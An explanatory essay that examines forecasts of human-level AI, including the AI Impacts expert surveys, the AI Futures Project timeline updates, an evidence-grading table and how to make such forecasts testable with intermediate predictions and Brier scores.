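In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others when machines could take over all human occupations, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It told both groups to assume that science would continue without disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

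The two dates are 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, and a consistent person couldn't put the occupations later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself. But both groups came from the same population, so most of the gap must come from the wording and not from different beliefs about the technology. One possible cause is that people who answered about occupations had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and how hard each would be to automate.

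Human-level machines by 2051 are more likely than not according to the first answer, but unlikely according to the second. The conclusion depends on which question was asked, so quoting only one answer amounts to choosing the conclusion.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain it. About 10 per cent of the people it invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

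Researchers' forecast date for human-level performance on tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The researchers changed their answers in response to events, but the 12-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggests that the earlier answers rested on little evidence.

Some of the survey's smaller predictions can already be tested. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 22 years (until 2045) to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems, with some help from people, produced proofs for two Millennium problems in 2026. Even allowing generously for that help, the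 respondents' dates look about two decades too late. Machines have done best in mathematics, so the error on other tasks may be smaller.

### How a forecast moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in more detail than most forecasters, so readers can see where judgement enters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because he updated the measured trend in METR's time horizons, but he also cut the 80 per cent horizon that such a coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

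The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.17 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours:

log₂(2,000 / 1.17) ≈ 10.7 doublings

At one doubling every four months, that takes 43 months from February 2026, until September 2029. Keeping the requirement at three years would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Even with the shorter requirement, steady doubling gives a date more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so his forecast also depends on the doubling speeding up.

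In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. The three writers now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

Then METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The term means roughly that a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35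 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard well above human-level machine intelligence.

Lifland and colleagues' August model, even in its most aggressive version, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. One of their new methods keeps that model but counts only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. This is a normal way to use new evidence if the model is sound. But when something happens that a model considered very unlikely, the model itself may be wrong, and so may the simulated futures that match the evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

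Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. The 1.7-fold figure is also uncertain. If the whole speed-up were 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80 per cent of the gain, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24-fold. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the possibility seriously but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

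The group has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025 to describe how AI would develop through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the final rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. In November they judged that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgements can be right because they concern different quantities, but either one alone would give the wrong impression of the scenario's accuracy.

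### From measurement to guesswork

The quarter-century forecast combines claims of very different quality. In the table below, "measured" means someone has observed the thing itself. "Extrapolated" means a forecaster has continued a measured trend beyond the data, and "modelled" means the answer comes from a calculation with some unmeasured inputs. "Guessed" means the claim rests on judgement alone.

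| Link in the forecast | Grade | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of present computers | Measured | Peak speeds overstate what most programs achieve |
| The speed of the brain | Modelled | Plausible estimates differ ten-thousandfold |
| Growth in computing until 2051 | Extrapolated to about 2030, then guessed | Studies of power and chip supply end around 2030 |
| The training a human-level model needs | Modelled | Nobody has trained one |
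| Better results on tasks with clear answers | Measured, then extrapolated | METR has few tasks longer than 16 hours |
| Equal success in ordinary work | Partly measured | The best data cover a few months at a few companies |
| Finding new ideas | Measured in mathematics | Machines have mostly answered people's questions |
| Changing how a field thinks | Guessed | No clear case exists yet |
| Choosing methods | Measured | Agents still abandon good approaches too early |
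| Choosing problems and judging results | Guessed | Direct tests are few, and machines did badly in them |
| AI research that speeds itself up | Modelled | METR studied one company for 11 weeks |
| Trust in machines that do not fear death | Guessed | Independent machines have hardly done such work |

A precise measurement early in an argument can make the later steps look firmer than they are. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work, up from 3.1 in mid-August. A forecaster who uses this ratio to predict when AI will do independent research still has to assume something about who chooses the problems.

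*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is cautious about this step. It reports "some tentative extrapolations" in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Naam would be more cautious, because his time horizons for real research work were far shorter than those the extrapolations start from.

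Trends in computing and test results support forecasts for the next few years, but very little supports a forecast for the 2040s. That gap won't matter if human-level machines arrive in the next few years. Otherwise, what happens in the last two decades of the period will depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Also, nearly all the measurements concern tasks that people have defined, so they can't establish when machines will be good at deciding what is worth doing.

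AI may help with forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them much worse at conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens. Nobody has yet measured how quickly their skill declines as questions become less ordinary. When machines will reach human level is a very unusual question, and AI forecasters get as little feedback on it as people do.

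### Using a wide range

Defenders of these forecasts reply that a wide range of dates can still guide decisions. Suppose that a government can prepare for human-level machines at a cost of 1, and that it will lose an extra 10 if they arrive by 2051 and it hasn't prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if

probability × 10 > 1, which means a probability above 10 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance at about 40 per cent by 2050, and Astral Codex Ten puts it at 75 per cent by 2045. The government should prepare under either estimate, so it has no reason to wait for the two to agree. Even someone relying only on the AI Impacts date of 2116 for occupations might put the chance by 2051 above 10 per cent, since the respondents gave 10 per cent by 2037.

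This reply is sound for precautions that are cheap and useful at any date, but weaker for decisions that depend on the year. Closing a university course in 2027 would be sensible if machines could do all its graduates' work by 2029, and wasteful if they couldn't until 2045. The forecasts differ most over these near dates, so they can't settle such a decision unless one of them deserves much more trust than the rest.

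A wide range is also useful only if the forecaster chose it carefully. Someone who says "between 2027 and 2100" will almost certainly avoid being wrong, but he gives the government nothing to use in its calculation. Probabilities for particular years are more useful, and other people can check them later.

### What makes a forecast testable

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had defined its terms more precisely and predicted intermediate steps. Intermediate predictions matter most for a long forecast, because checking the forecast only in 2051 would be too late to use the answer. Predictions for 2028, 2031 and 2036 would show much sooner whether the reasoning was any good.

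A testable forecast also needs a deadline, a probability and an agreed way to decide the outcome. Legg has proposed a way to decide it. An AI would first have to pass a broad set of cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months looking for a typical task that it failed, and it would qualify only if they found none. This addresses the concern that developers train for known tests, but people would have to agree beforehand on which tasks count as typical.

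One outcome can't show that a probability was right. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together, often with the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's former estimate of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. His new estimate of 65 per cent will score about 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives by 2028 and about 0.42 if it doesn't. A single good score could be luck, but a low average over dozens of intermediate predictions would be hard to achieve by chance.

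Kurzweil's prediction about the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills sets a deadline, "within a quarter of a century", but gives no probability and does not say who would judge whether it came true. A testable version might give a 60 per cent chance that a single AI system will have passed a specific test by 31 December 2051. The system would do the work of randomly chosen professionals in 50 named occupations for a year each, with no more supervision than they receive. Their usual employers, without knowing who did the work, would have to rate it at least as highly as the professionals' own in 45 of the 50 occupations. The forecaster would have to publish the list of occupations now, along with the number in which AI is expected to meet this standard by 2030, 2035 and 2040.
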